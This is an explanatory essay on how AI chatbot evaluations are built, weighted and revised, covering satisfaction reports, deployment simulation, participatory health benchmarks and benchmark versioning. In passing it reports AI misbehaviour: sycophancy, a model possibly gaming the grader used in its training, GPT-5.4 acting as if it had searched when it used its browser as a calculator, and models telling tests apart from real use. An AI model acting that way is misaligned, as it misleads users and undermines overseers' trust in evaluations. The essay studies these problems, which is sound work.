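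But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. The card doesn't specify whether the same grader produced the training scores and the test results. If it did, part of the improvement could come from GPT-5 learning to score well with that grader. Having people independently grade some of the answers would help show whether this happened.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* described new tests, including one of emotional reliance, and published results for an update to ChatGPT's default model. By September 2026, OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI introduced these tests mainly because that model can attack computers and act by itself, so they only partly fulfil a promise about personality and tone.

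The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to judge. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures usefulness over time, but gives no details. It also says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. People may return because a chatbot is useful or because it flatters them, so return visits share some of the weakness of thumbs-up ratings. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether expert testers now have more influence over launches.

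### Asking people whether they got what they wanted

None of these signals records what the user was trying to do. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) introduced a browser extension that collects this information from users. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user describes it, gives its purpose, explains how it went, rates it from 1 to 5 and shares a link to the transcript.

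In a two-week pilot, 26 students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 from 25 students had usable transcripts. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 of the conversations failed, which the study reports as 23.1%. The overall average doesn't show this because the failed conversations still averaged 3.02, while the others averaged 4.54. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4, and said that about 10% of what the model had told them was inaccurate.

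Satisfaction and success are therefore related but different. The pilot can't show exactly how much they differ, because the researchers counted a conversation as a failure when either the student's comments or a low rating showed that the goal hadn't been met. That definition accounts for some of the difference in ratings between failed and successful conversations.

Students reported failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up messages and 12.0% of those with a single exchange. If the conversations were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be roughly 7 to 29 percentage points, but most students submitted several reports, so the real uncertainty is larger. People write again when an answer is wrong, and some tasks, such as fixing code, are both harder and more likely to need several attempts, so the longer conversations probably didn't cause the failures. Nam and colleagues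 found a similar pattern, with about 10 turns in negative conversations and 4 in neutral ones.

A company that treats long conversations as a sign of interest could therefore count some failures as successes. But 70% of the longer conversations in the pilot didn't fail, so length alone is also a poor way to detect failure.

The most common failure found in the transcripts and comments was that the model misunderstood the request. This happened in 15 conversations, which had an average rating of 2.80. The seven conversations with factual errors had a higher average rating of 3.57. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that students noticed only some of the errors. Students can't report errors they don't notice, so even a detailed report is a weak measure of accuracy.

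The pilot was small and took place at one university. The researchers asked students to report conversations worth reflecting on and to leave out anything private. Students chose which ones to report, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower than 23.1%. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations to see how unusual the reported ones are.

### Testing new models on past conversations

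People can rate a model or report problems only after they have used it. Developers can estimate how a new model will behave before release by testing it on conversations that people had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages, because the rest depends on the old model's answers, and have the new model write the next answer. Automatic graders then check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders check real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with their forecasts.

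Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared their simulation method with tests made of prompts that had caused trouble before, which aren't a fair sample of ordinary use. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

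The simulation did less well against the guess that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that guess for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not overall. Its forecast was far too low for how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

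Models are also less likely to label real conversations as tests than conversations from traditional evaluations. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations and 5.4% of real ones. It flagged simulated conversations at close to the same rate as real ones.

OpenAI already publishes forecasts of this kind. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it estimated that 99.9534% of the model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, so about 47 in 100,000 would not. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

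Outside researchers can't see this traffic, but they can use public chats. When Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

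Past conversations make a test more realistic, but somebody still has to decide what to look for. To catch the sycophancy, a simulation before the April 2025 launch would have needed a grader for it or a reviewer who noticed it. The method includes a search for new kinds of misbehaviour, which found the calculator problem in a later check, but that is only one case. The test is also likely to miss very rare failures. If something happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

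Williams and colleagues' sample also excludes business customers, users who don't let OpenAI use their data, and conversations with attached files. A law firm's conversations about contracts it uploaded would therefore be missing. Past traffic also can't include requests that people never made. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of users who didn't submit a task because the old system was too slow.

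## Letting stakeholders decide what is measured and how it is weighted

Developers and researchers usually decide what an evaluation measures, even when its questions come from real conversations. They could share that decision with stakeholders, meaning the people who use a model, live with its effects or have to act on its evaluation. For example, patients could help design a test of health advice as well as rate the answers.

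### Three decisions

Stakeholders can help define the construct, grade the answers or weight the results. For a health chatbot, they might define good advice as advice that people can understand as well as advice that is medically correct. They might then grade whether a particular answer meets that standard, and decide how much clarity should count against accuracy in the total. (In Wallach and colleagues' four levels, the weights belong with the definition, because they determine what the total means.)

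The weights alone can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Total with 70% weight on accuracy | Total with 50% weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 81 | 75 |
| Model B | 75 | 85 | 78 | 80 |

Suppose model A scores 90 on accuracy and 60 on clarity, while model B scores 75 on accuracy and 85 on clarity. If accuracy has weight $w$ and clarity $1-w$, A's overall score is $60 + 30w$ and B's is $85 - 10w$, so A ranks higher whenever $w$ is above 0.625. More testing wouldn't settle which model is better overall, because two people can agree on all four scores and still want different weights. If A were better on both criteria, the weights wouldn't affect the ranking.

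### Health questions in three Indian languages

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) tested how well models answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Stakeholders helped both define what was measured and grade the answers.

The researchers first interviewed representatives of five Indian civil-society organisations that work on healthcare, four of which had already deployed a chatbot. From the interviews they drew eight topics, such as maternal health and care for older relatives, and added a catch-all category. Fifteen paid native speakers, five for each of three languages, then each wrote roughly six questions per topic, for a total of 810.

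One question is whether women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. In another, a woman says that the older women at home want a baby breastfed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it, and she asks what to do. A good answer to the second has to help her when her family and her doctors disagree.

Translated exam questions are unlikely to test this, because few of them involve a disapproving relative. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) translates 29 MMLU subjects into 16 Indian languages and presents the medical ones, including anatomy and clinical knowledge, as relevant to health-advice bots. These questions can show whether a model knows medicine in Kannada, which also matters.

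Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated answers from three models on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and compared the answers in pairs. Two LLM judges did the same. The judges gave nearly everything high marks, and their ratings correlated only about 0.13 with people's, compared with 0.40 with each other's. In the paired comparisons, people preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o's judgments favored Sarvam-M.

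Hamna and colleagues think people were more sensitive to missing information, subtle errors and weaknesses in particular languages. That is plausible, but inconsistent human grading would also lower the correlation. They didn't test the models on a generic benchmark, so the study can't show whether models rank differently on the community's questions than on exam questions.

### What was lost between the interviews and the test

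The organisations stressed that a good answer should begin by asking for details that people often leave out. But the test allowed only one answer to each question, and none of the four criteria mentions asking for details. The organisations also wanted answers to take account of a person's family and social situation, which isn't a separate criterion either. The final criteria could have come from almost any benchmark, so the consultation seems to have changed the questions much more than the grading.

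The organisations also disagreed. One favoured reassuring answers, even slightly optimistic ones, while another wanted complete facts with references. The organisations reported that community health workers preferred short answers, and that patients and carers preferred longer, more comforting ones. The researchers merged this advice into one rubric asking for enough detail without too many words. They also gave all the models the same word limit, so the results can't show which model would suit each group.

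The 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and 14 had been to university. They may know what an older relative worries about, but that doesn't replace asking the relative. The sample questions they saw also influenced what they wrote, and one about snakebite led to several about rat bites.

The researchers also adapted 780 questions from real chatbot logs but left them out of the evaluation, partly because they lacked the context to make sense alone. Excluding them was reasonable for a test with one answer per question, but it removed some of the vagueness that makes real consultations difficult.

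Hamna and colleagues plan to consult civil-society organisations continuously. The organisations would review the topics, questions and rubrics during each evaluation, and recommend experts to grade answers. A few "anchor" organisations might take a larger role and bring in others. The five organisations in the pilot weren't paid and had only a few hours to spare, so the researchers also plan to compensate them.

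The pilot has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, according to *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public influence over AI and was a partner in the pilot. In the larger version, experts also check a sample of the community's grades. The non-profit reports that the experts' and the community's judgments agreed but doesn't say how closely. Anthropic is working with the same partners on evaluations for agriculture and law.

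### Tests that outsiders can add to

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Weval, a platform where people without technical training can write their own tests. A contributor writes a file with prompts and, for each prompt, a list of things a good answer should do. LLM judges score each answer from 0 to 1 on every item in the list. The contributor can give some prompts more weight than others, so one person can choose the prompts, the criteria and the weights.

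Suppose a model scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 on four prompts about mental health, and the last involves a suicidal user. The unweighted average is 0.80. If the contributor gives the last prompt five times the weight of each of the others, the average falls to $4/8$, or 0.50.

Weval periodically reruns the tests, so a new file can affect how people see models that are already in use. A file can also contain alternative sets of criteria for a good answer. The Indian organisations could have used this to accept either a short, reassuring answer or a complete one with references.

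The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes several uses of the platform. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the organisation worked with local groups to test models on practical questions for voters. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local context.

In another project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with over 70% consensus across the political groups. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* instead uses about 500 prompts and five types of bias that the company defined itself. People who distrust AI companies have more reason to accept the publicly developed definition, though involving the public doesn't guarantee a better measure.

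Combining such tests also raises the question of how to weight them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* describes merging contributions into composite leaderboards. In a plain average, a field that contributed most of the tests would dominate the result, even though nobody had decided that it mattered most. The many law questions in MMLU raise the same problem.

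### Weights from choice experiments

*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes making the weighting explicit with conjoint analysis, a kind of choice experiment from market research. People choose between invented options that differ in several ways, and a statistical model infers how much each feature matters to them. For example, someone who chooses a clear chatbot with 80% accuracy over a confusing one with 90% values that gain in clarity more than the ten points of accuracy.

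A part-worth is the inferred value of one level of a feature. Waggoner sums a metric's part-worths to measure a group's preference for it. This is a weakness, because only the differences between part-worths are meaningful. Part-worths of 0, 1 and 2 for low, medium and high accuracy describe the same preferences as −2, −1 and 0, but the first set sums to 3 and the second to −3. The gap between the highest and lowest part-worths is 2 in both cases, so it would be a safer measure.

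Each group's preferences then become the strengths of its links to the metrics, in a network that also connects metrics with one another and with parts of the model. In the simplest version, the benchmark's weight for metric $k$ is the average

$$\bar{w}_k = \frac{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}{\sum_h a_h}$$

where $w_{hk}$ is the weight that group $h$ gives the metric and $a_h$ is the importance of the group. Suppose doctors want 90% of the weight on accuracy and patients want 40%. If the groups count equally, the average is 65%, and model A from the earlier example beats B by 79.5 to 78.5. But with the patients' own weights, B would win by 81 to 72.

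Someone also has to choose $a_h$, because the choice experiment can measure what each group wants but can't determine how much each group should count. Counting patients twice as heavily as doctors would lower the weight on accuracy to about 57% and put B first.

The weights change as people's preferences do. Leaving out the network and a second term meant to stop one metric from dominating, the rule is

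$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,(g_t - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current weight, $g_t$ is the weight that the latest choices imply, and $\eta$ controls the size of each step. If the weight on clarity is 0.40, people now want 0.60 and $\eta$ is 0.25, the weight moves to 0.45, then to about 0.49. The organisers can also set bounds. With an upper limit of 0.50, the weight would stop there.

Waggoner states that, under standard assumptions, the changes keep shrinking, and that the weights settle if the steps are small enough and the signals are well behaved. The paper relies on known results for this and doesn't give a full proof. The steps must be small because, if $\eta$ were 2, the weight in the example would alternate between 0.40 and 0.80 forever unless a bound stopped it.

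Stable weights make a benchmark easier to interpret from one survey to the next, but they aren't evidence that it is valid. If every group asked for more headings, the weight on headings would settle as smoothly as a weight on accuracy. The weights would also settle if the accuracy scores came from a faulty answer key. Waggoner presents no data, so researchers still need to test whether scores weighted this way predict how useful a model is to each group.

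The rule also assumes that people report their preferences honestly. In the example, patients could claim to want only 30% of the weight on accuracy. The average would fall to 60%, and B would win by 79 to 78. Waggoner leaves such strategic behaviour to future work.

### The case for participation

Developers can't test for a problem that hasn't occurred to them. According to Outlook India's *AI Summit 2026* (2026), the Microsoft researcher Kalika Bali argues that Western models are built around race and largely overlook caste, the main line of inequality in India. Such a model could get a perfect score on a bias benchmark that covered only race and gender.

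The Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of a woman who tells a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but doesn't want to send him to jail. The chatbot replies in English, cites the relevant law and tells her how to file a complaint. The reply is legally correct and would probably pass many benchmarks. People who know the local system would also want the chatbot to explain that a protection order is different from sending him to jail, or to offer the number of a confidential helpline.

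Supporters also point out that leaving the public out doesn't make a test neutral. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that many benchmarks contain judgments about what models ought to do while appearing neutral. Any overall score also depends on weights that someone chose, even if they chose to count everything equally.

### When participation can mislead

The main objection is that participation can let majority opinion settle questions of fact. One person in the Indian study asked whether eating papaya leaves helps with dengue. If most raters believed it does, a model could gain points by agreeing with them even if the leaves don't help. The raters said they found accuracy hard to judge and were more confident about clarity and relevance.

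This is a good reason to leave medical accuracy to experts and clinical evidence, but not to exclude the public from everything else. Patients are the best judges of whether they understand an answer, and they may know better than doctors whether they can afford to follow it. Szymanski and colleagues' comparison of experts' and lay users' criteria suggests that the two groups notice different things.

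Some constructs depend partly on how people react to a model's answers. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans judged the political slant of answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Asking people is the right way to measure perceived slant, but most readers can see an accurate answer as slanted. A benchmark that treated perceived slant as error could reward models for leaving out inconvenient facts.

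Organised groups may also gain too much influence, since they have the time to attend interviews or write tests. Selecting participants at random would help, but it would bring in fewer people with relevant experience. The usual way of making benchmarks has the same problem, since developers and researchers have influence without being representative. Publishing who contributed and who chose the weights would at least make the imbalance visible.

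*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. That would include what a government requires of a public health chatbot. A team comparing two versions of its own coding tool probably needs only to ask the people who will use it.

### When to publish separate scores

Averaging can hide disagreement, but whether that disagreement calls for separate scores depends on its cause. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, answers gain or lose points for the rubric criteria they meet (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether an answer met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

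Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so the physicians didn't divide into strict and lenient graders. No two medical specialties had clearly different rates of disagreement either. Publishing separate scores for cardiologists and family doctors would therefore probably add little.

Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts (28.0% of cases) than when there was no such uncertainty (13.2%). When the medical question itself was uncertain but nothing was missing, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases. Clearer scenarios might reduce some of the disagreement, although these types of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Most cases had only two graders, so it is hard to tell a real difference of opinion from an occasional mistake.

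Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for cases on which physicians agree and cases on which they disagree. Failures on the agreed cases are probably mistakes, but a model may fail a contested case only because its answer matches one physician's judgment and not the other's.

Separate scores for different groups make more sense when the groups want different things, as with the health workers who preferred short answers and the patients who preferred longer ones. An average might favour medium-length answers that suit neither. Evaluators can check whether these differences affect the ranking by ordering the models with each group's grades and weights. A single total does little harm if the order stays the same, but if it changes, they can publish the separate results and the weighting at which the order reverses. In the first example, a hospital could then choose A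 if it thinks accuracy deserves more than 62.5% of the weight, and B if it thinks accuracy deserves less.

For some criteria, a minimum standard works better than a weight in an average. If an answer recommends a dangerous dose, a high score for clarity shouldn't offset the error, because clarity makes the dangerous advice easier to follow. FrontierCode similarly gives zero to a patch with a blocking fault. Stakeholders can help decide which failures are unacceptable, while experts check whether an answer contains one.

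## A procedure for changing an evaluation in response to feedback

When people find a fault in an evaluation, someone has to decide what to change and how to compare the new scores with the old ones. Working in rounds is an old idea. *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation* (Crouch, Gaizauskas and Netter, 1995), which advised the European Commission, recommended building language software in small parts and letting users test each part before accepting it.

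In *Robustness Gym*, Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to the tests themselves. A developer chooses what to test, builds the test, saves it in a versioned collection, and uses the results to choose the next test. In a three-hour trial with a Salesforce team, they tested a sentiment-detection model on 172 groups of examples and found 12 on which it did worse, by up to 18%. The method can find faults quickly, but one session isn't enough to tell whether repeated rounds improve the tests.

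The procedure below has eight steps. Nobody seems to have tested them all together, so the last column gives the evidence for each one.

| Step | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the use | Otherwise nobody can tell a repair from a change of subject | Reasoned advice |
| 2. Collect feedback from a random sample as well as from volunteers | People who complain may not be typical users | Studies show the bias, but combining the two is advice |
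| 3. Find the cause of each complaint | Similar complaints can call for different changes | Tested on one benchmark |
| 4. Revise only what the cause requires | Every extra change makes scores harder to compare | Reasoned advice |
| 5. Test the revision on answers nobody used to write it | A rubric can fit a few answers too closely | Tested for rubrics, with mixed results |
| 6. Score old and new models on both versions | This separates a better model from an easier test | Tried on real benchmarks |
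| 7. Publish a version record | Readers need to know which scores they can compare | Existing practice, with little evidence of its effects |
| 8. Set a date and triggers for rechecking or retirement | Scores can look normal after a test has gone out of date | Reasoned advice, with arbitrary time limits |

### Stating the claim and collecting feedback

In a hypothetical example, a public health service runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines and common symptoms. Its test has 400 questions, and nurses use a rubric to pass or fail each answer. The service writes down that the score estimates how often adults get a correct answer they can act on, and that it will use the score to decide whether to replace the current model. A later complaint that the assistant can't book appointments may be fair, but it isn't a reason to change this test.

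Writing down the claim can also expose a weak measure. In *Sports Agent*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a sports chatbot from Alibaba. They measured how rich its answers were by their average length, which rose from 241 to 622 characters. That increase would be poor evidence for the claim that users learn more, because padding also makes answers longer.

Crouch and colleagues distinguish what users need, based on facts such as their training and eyesight, from what users say they want and what they do when using a system. These can conflict. Users might ask the health service for shorter answers but then keep writing back for the details left out.

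Suppose the service receives 60 complaints about the assistant's tone and 5 about wrong doses. Nurses then read a random sample of 300 conversations and find 6 wrong doses and 3 cases of bad tone. So wrong doses are probably at least as common as bad tone, but users often don't notice them. The complaints are still useful because they can reveal faults too rare to appear in the sample.

*Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023), the report of a seminar on testing search engines and similar systems, describes a similar combination. One speaker, Philipp Schaer, proposed recording how ordinary users behave while experts label results, and adding the experts' labels to a growing test collection that keeps track of its versions. Earlier studies with real users had collected few clicks and had no way to include expert feedback.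 Schaer's proposal isn't evidence that the combination works, because it was only a plan for a system. The report also warns that the time of recruitment affects who takes part. For example, a survey during working hours may miss people with full-time jobs.

### Keeping some feedback out of training

The service should split the feedback into a training set and a test set before its developers start using it. If they train the new model on a complaint and the evaluators turn the same complaint into a test question, a correct answer may show only that the model has learned that correction. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o had a related problem, because users' ratings helped both to train the model and to judge it.

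Chen and colleagues at Alibaba divide each batch of cases from their sports chatbot in two. They use one part to diagnose faults and draft changes to the chatbot's instructions, and the other only to test those changes. They accept a change if the score on the second part rises by more than the noise in the grading. One change, which told the chatbot to look up facts before answering, raised that score from 65.3 to 71.1. This shows the division is practical, though they didn't measure how misleading the scores would have been without it.

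Dividing the reports at random isn't enough if 20 people report the same error, because some of those reports will end up on each side. The service could keep all reports of one error together, but then its developers would never hear about some errors, which would be unacceptable for a dangerous dose. A better rule is to tell developers about every dangerous error immediately and have the evaluators write new questions about the same weakness, for instance with a different pair of medicines. The developers shouldn't see those questions.

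### Finding the cause of a complaint

A complaint can be due to a fault in the model, a test item or a grading criterion, or to a construct that the test leaves out.

| Complaint | What the service finds | Cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It said grapefruit juice was fine with my medicine" | The answer was wrong, and the test would have failed it | Model fault | The model |
| "The test failed a correct answer about a vaccine" | The answer key follows old guidance | Item fault | The answer key |
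| "It tells me to see a doctor about every cold" | The rubric requires every answer to recommend a doctor | Criterion fault | The criterion |
| "It never asked what else I was taking" | Every test question already includes the relevant facts | Missing construct | Add a separate test of asking for missing information |

To sort complaints this way, the service has to check whether the answer was bad and whether the test would have failed it. If both are true, the test works and the problem is in the model. If the test grades the answer wrongly, the service can check whether the error affects one question or every question that uses the criterion. A complaint can also have both causes, since the assistant may send everyone to a doctor because its developers trained it to satisfy the faulty criterion.

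A missing construct is the hardest flaw to notice by looking only at the test itself. *GrowLoop* (2026), which describes a system for testing conversations, points out that questions generated from a rubric can only test what the rubric already names. One remedy is to also ask graders for an overall impression. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a reviewer's overall ratings of an unreleased version fell for weeks because of something that none of the rubric's items covered. Almost all the ratings came from one person, so this is a useful example but not strong evidence.

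*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of sorting complaints. It audits Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing computer commands. The benchmark's makers had reviewed the tasks carefully, but within months it had more than 50 open fault reports. Each report showed that something might be wrong but didn't show why. Some of the proposed repairs just loosened a check until it accepted the answer in question.

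Buchanan and colleagues found 28 tasks that needed repair, some with several faults. In 57% of the 28, the instructions didn't match the tests. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package, and 29% had problems with the computing environment, such as too little memory. Two AI coding assistants sorted the tasks separately, and their agreement on the main fault was 0.80 (1 is perfect). Cheaper models agreed much less about which tasks had outside changes, with scores of 0.21 to 0.41. Rerunning the known correct solution was a better way to find those tasks.

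The sorting can still be wrong despite this agreement. The reported accuracy implies that the process flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that were eventually repaired. Even this somewhat overstates the process's accuracy, because the same process helped choose the repairs. It is therefore a good way to decide which tasks people should look at first, but people still have to make the final decision.

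The number of complaints needed to justify a change depends on the cause of the problem. Chen and colleagues wait for several separate cases before they edit their chatbot's instructions, since a single failure may be bad luck. Waiting also makes sense before changing a grading criterion, which affects many answers. But one confirmed error in an answer key is enough reason to correct the key.

### Revising the test and checking the revision

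The health service corrects 12 answer keys and rewrites the criterion about doctors so that an answer must recommend seeing one only when the symptoms warrant it. It keeps the same 400 questions and adds a separate test, with its own score, of whether the model asks for missing information.

The service should take any new questions from a random sample of conversations, whether or not the old model answered them well. Choosing questions because they led to complaints would be unfair to the old model, just as items written to defeat one model are unfair to it.

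The service then checks both rubrics against the blind judgments of nurses who took no part in the revision. If, on 120 fresh answers from several models, the old rubric matches the nurses' judgments 90 times and the new one 105 times, the revision seems to be a real improvement.

*SkillCoach* (2026) reports a similar check, comparing an original and a revised rubric on 50 cases from ten groups of tasks set aside for the purpose. The judge was a different model from the one that wrote the rubrics, and the results favoured the revised rubric. But the judge assessed how well each rubric covered what mattered, which is weaker evidence than comparing the grades the rubrics produce.

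Revision also needs a stopping point, because criteria drift may lead graders to want further changes after each new set of answers. Crouch and colleagues suggest at most about three rounds for each part of a system, and recommend repeating earlier tests after every change. *DeepFact* (2026), which describes a benchmark that AI agents help to correct, suggests stopping when the budget runs out, when accuracy on a small hidden set of checked items levels off, or on a date chosen in advance. It also has people check the work again once agents have changed about 5% of the benchmark's verdicts, which would be 20 in a 400-question test. These limits are sensible, but they are based on judgment rather than experiments.

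### Scoring both models on both versions

The old model scored 82% on version 1. On version 2, the stricter criterion fails 40 answers that used to pass, and the corrected keys pass 8 that used to fail, so its score falls to 74%. The new model scores 79% on version 2. Someone who saw only the published scores, 82% and then 79%, would think the assistant had got worse.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
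|---|---|---|
| Old model | 82% | 74% |
| New model | 83% | 79% |

The apparent fall of 3 points has two parts:

$$79 - 82 = (74 - 82) + (79 - 74) = -8 + 5$$

Changing the test lowered the score by 8 points, and changing the model raised it by 5. Both models answered the same questions, so the service can also estimate the uncertainty in the model's gain from the questions on which their results differ. If the new model passed 44 questions that the old one failed and failed 24 that the old one passed, the 95% interval for the gain would be about 1 to 9 points.

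The new model gains only 1 point on version 1, which makes sense if its main improvement is that it no longer sends everyone to a doctor, because the old rubric gave no credit for that. The nurses' blind judgments are the reason to trust the 5-point gain more than the 1-point gain. But the service wrote the new criterion after complaints about the old model, and the new model may have faults that nobody has noticed yet. Before the service relies on the gain, nurses should read some of the new model's answers without the rubric and look for faults that version 2 would miss.

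Subtracting 8 points from every other model's version 1 score would also be a mistake, because the repairs helped some agents much more than others. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench and found very similar rankings (a correlation of 0.958). On average, an agent that scored 50% on the old version would score about 54% on the new one. But Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored over 7 points more than this relation predicted and rose three places, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before.

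Old models can also become unavailable. When METR updated its measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, it recalculated the results for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer public (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *DeepFact* recommends grading stored answers again under a named version, which works when only the answer keys or criteria have changed. If the questions have changed, the old model has to answer the new ones, so the health service should keep it running until it has.

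METR changed its testing software as well as its tasks, so it ran some models with both the old and the new software on the same tasks. The results were very similar for the three models it tested this way on the new tasks, so it could attribute most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

### When the construct has changed

The 5-point gain is easy to interpret because both versions are meant to measure the same thing. The service could also have gotten the same totals by keeping 320 complete questions and replacing the other 80 with vague ones, for which a good answer must start by asking for more information.

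| | Complete questions | Vague questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 82.5% | 40% | 74% |
| New model | 80% | 75% | 79% |

The new model still gains 5 points, but it is slightly worse at answering complete questions and much better at asking for missing facts. If vague questions make up a share $v$ of the test, the gain in percentage points is

$$37.5v - 2.5$$

This is 5 when $v$ is 20% but becomes negative when $v$ is below about 6.7%. Running both models on both versions can't determine what $v$ should be. A random sample of conversations could show what share of questions are vague, but the service might reasonably give vague questions more weight than their share if failing to ask is especially dangerous. Publishing the two scores separately would be clearer.

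When METR changed the tasks it uses to estimate models' time horizons, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of how long time horizons have taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different trend. It considers the new set better overall, but says the update showed how important it is to define which tasks the measure is supposed to represent.

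Evidence from outside the test can help if people agree on what they want. Crouch and colleagues called for comparing technical measures with how well systems serve their users, which they complained had received little attention. The health service could follow up a sample of users and check which version of the test better predicts whether they took the right action. That wouldn't help if some people wanted accurate answers to clear questions and others wanted something closer to a consultation, because they would disagree about which outcome to predict.

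### What to publish

The record for version 2 should state the claim, list the 12 corrected keys, give the old and new wording of the criterion with the reason for the change, and report all four scores. It should also give each model's settings. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower with one set of supporting software than with another, but the gap closed when they allowed more time. A reader who didn't know the time limit could easily misunderstand either score.

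Only some changes to an evaluation need a new version. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons to AI agents, requires a new release for a corrected label or a new source of data, and keeps the old release available and unchanged. A clearer explanation needs only a note in the changelog. *GrowLoop* versions the rubric and test cases together, which is sensible because a score depends on both.

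Without such rules, people may compare scores from different tests that share a name. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found no explicit versioning for SWE-bench, from which SWE-bench Verified is drawn, and noted that its various subsets complicate comparisons. Costa argues that measuring progress over time requires linking the versions explicitly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a good example of a public record. It keeps the old and current results on one page, labelled by version, with links to the data and code.

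Whether to publish the questions is a harder decision, because publishing them lets outsiders find faults but may also put the questions into training data. An earlier outside audit, along with public reports and suggested repairs, identified about half of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) recommend making test data available but protecting it, for example by encrypting it or adding a unique marker so that developers can exclude it from training. They acknowledge that benchmark makers can't force developers to exclude it.

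The health service could publish its rubric, its version record and 40 sample questions. It could let outside doctors inspect the remaining questions privately, then release them when it retires them. This would produce fewer reports than full publication, but the service uses the score to make decisions about patients, so a leak would do more harm than a leak of a test used only in research.

### When to check again and when to retire a test

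A fixed test makes it easy to compare versions of a model. Chen and colleagues used the same test for 30 successive versions of their sports chatbot's instructions, and the score rose from 78.2 to 89.0, with a peak of 89.5 at version 19. Because the questions stayed the same, dips along the way could be signs that a fix for one problem had caused another.

But the questions people ask can change quickly. Questions about players changing teams made up 3.4% of the chatbot's traffic during the playoffs and 32.1% in the off-season. Before the chatbot had regular updates, its weekly factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% in eight weeks. A fixed test could easily miss such a decline if it contained few of the new questions.

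*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes the opposite dangers of tests no longer covering what a system does and tests fitting its known good answers too closely. The health service could reasonably compromise by keeping 300 questions fixed and replacing the other 100 every three months with questions from a new random sample. It should report the two scores separately, because the fixed questions are better for tracking progress and the new ones are better for deciding whether the assistant is ready for this winter's users.

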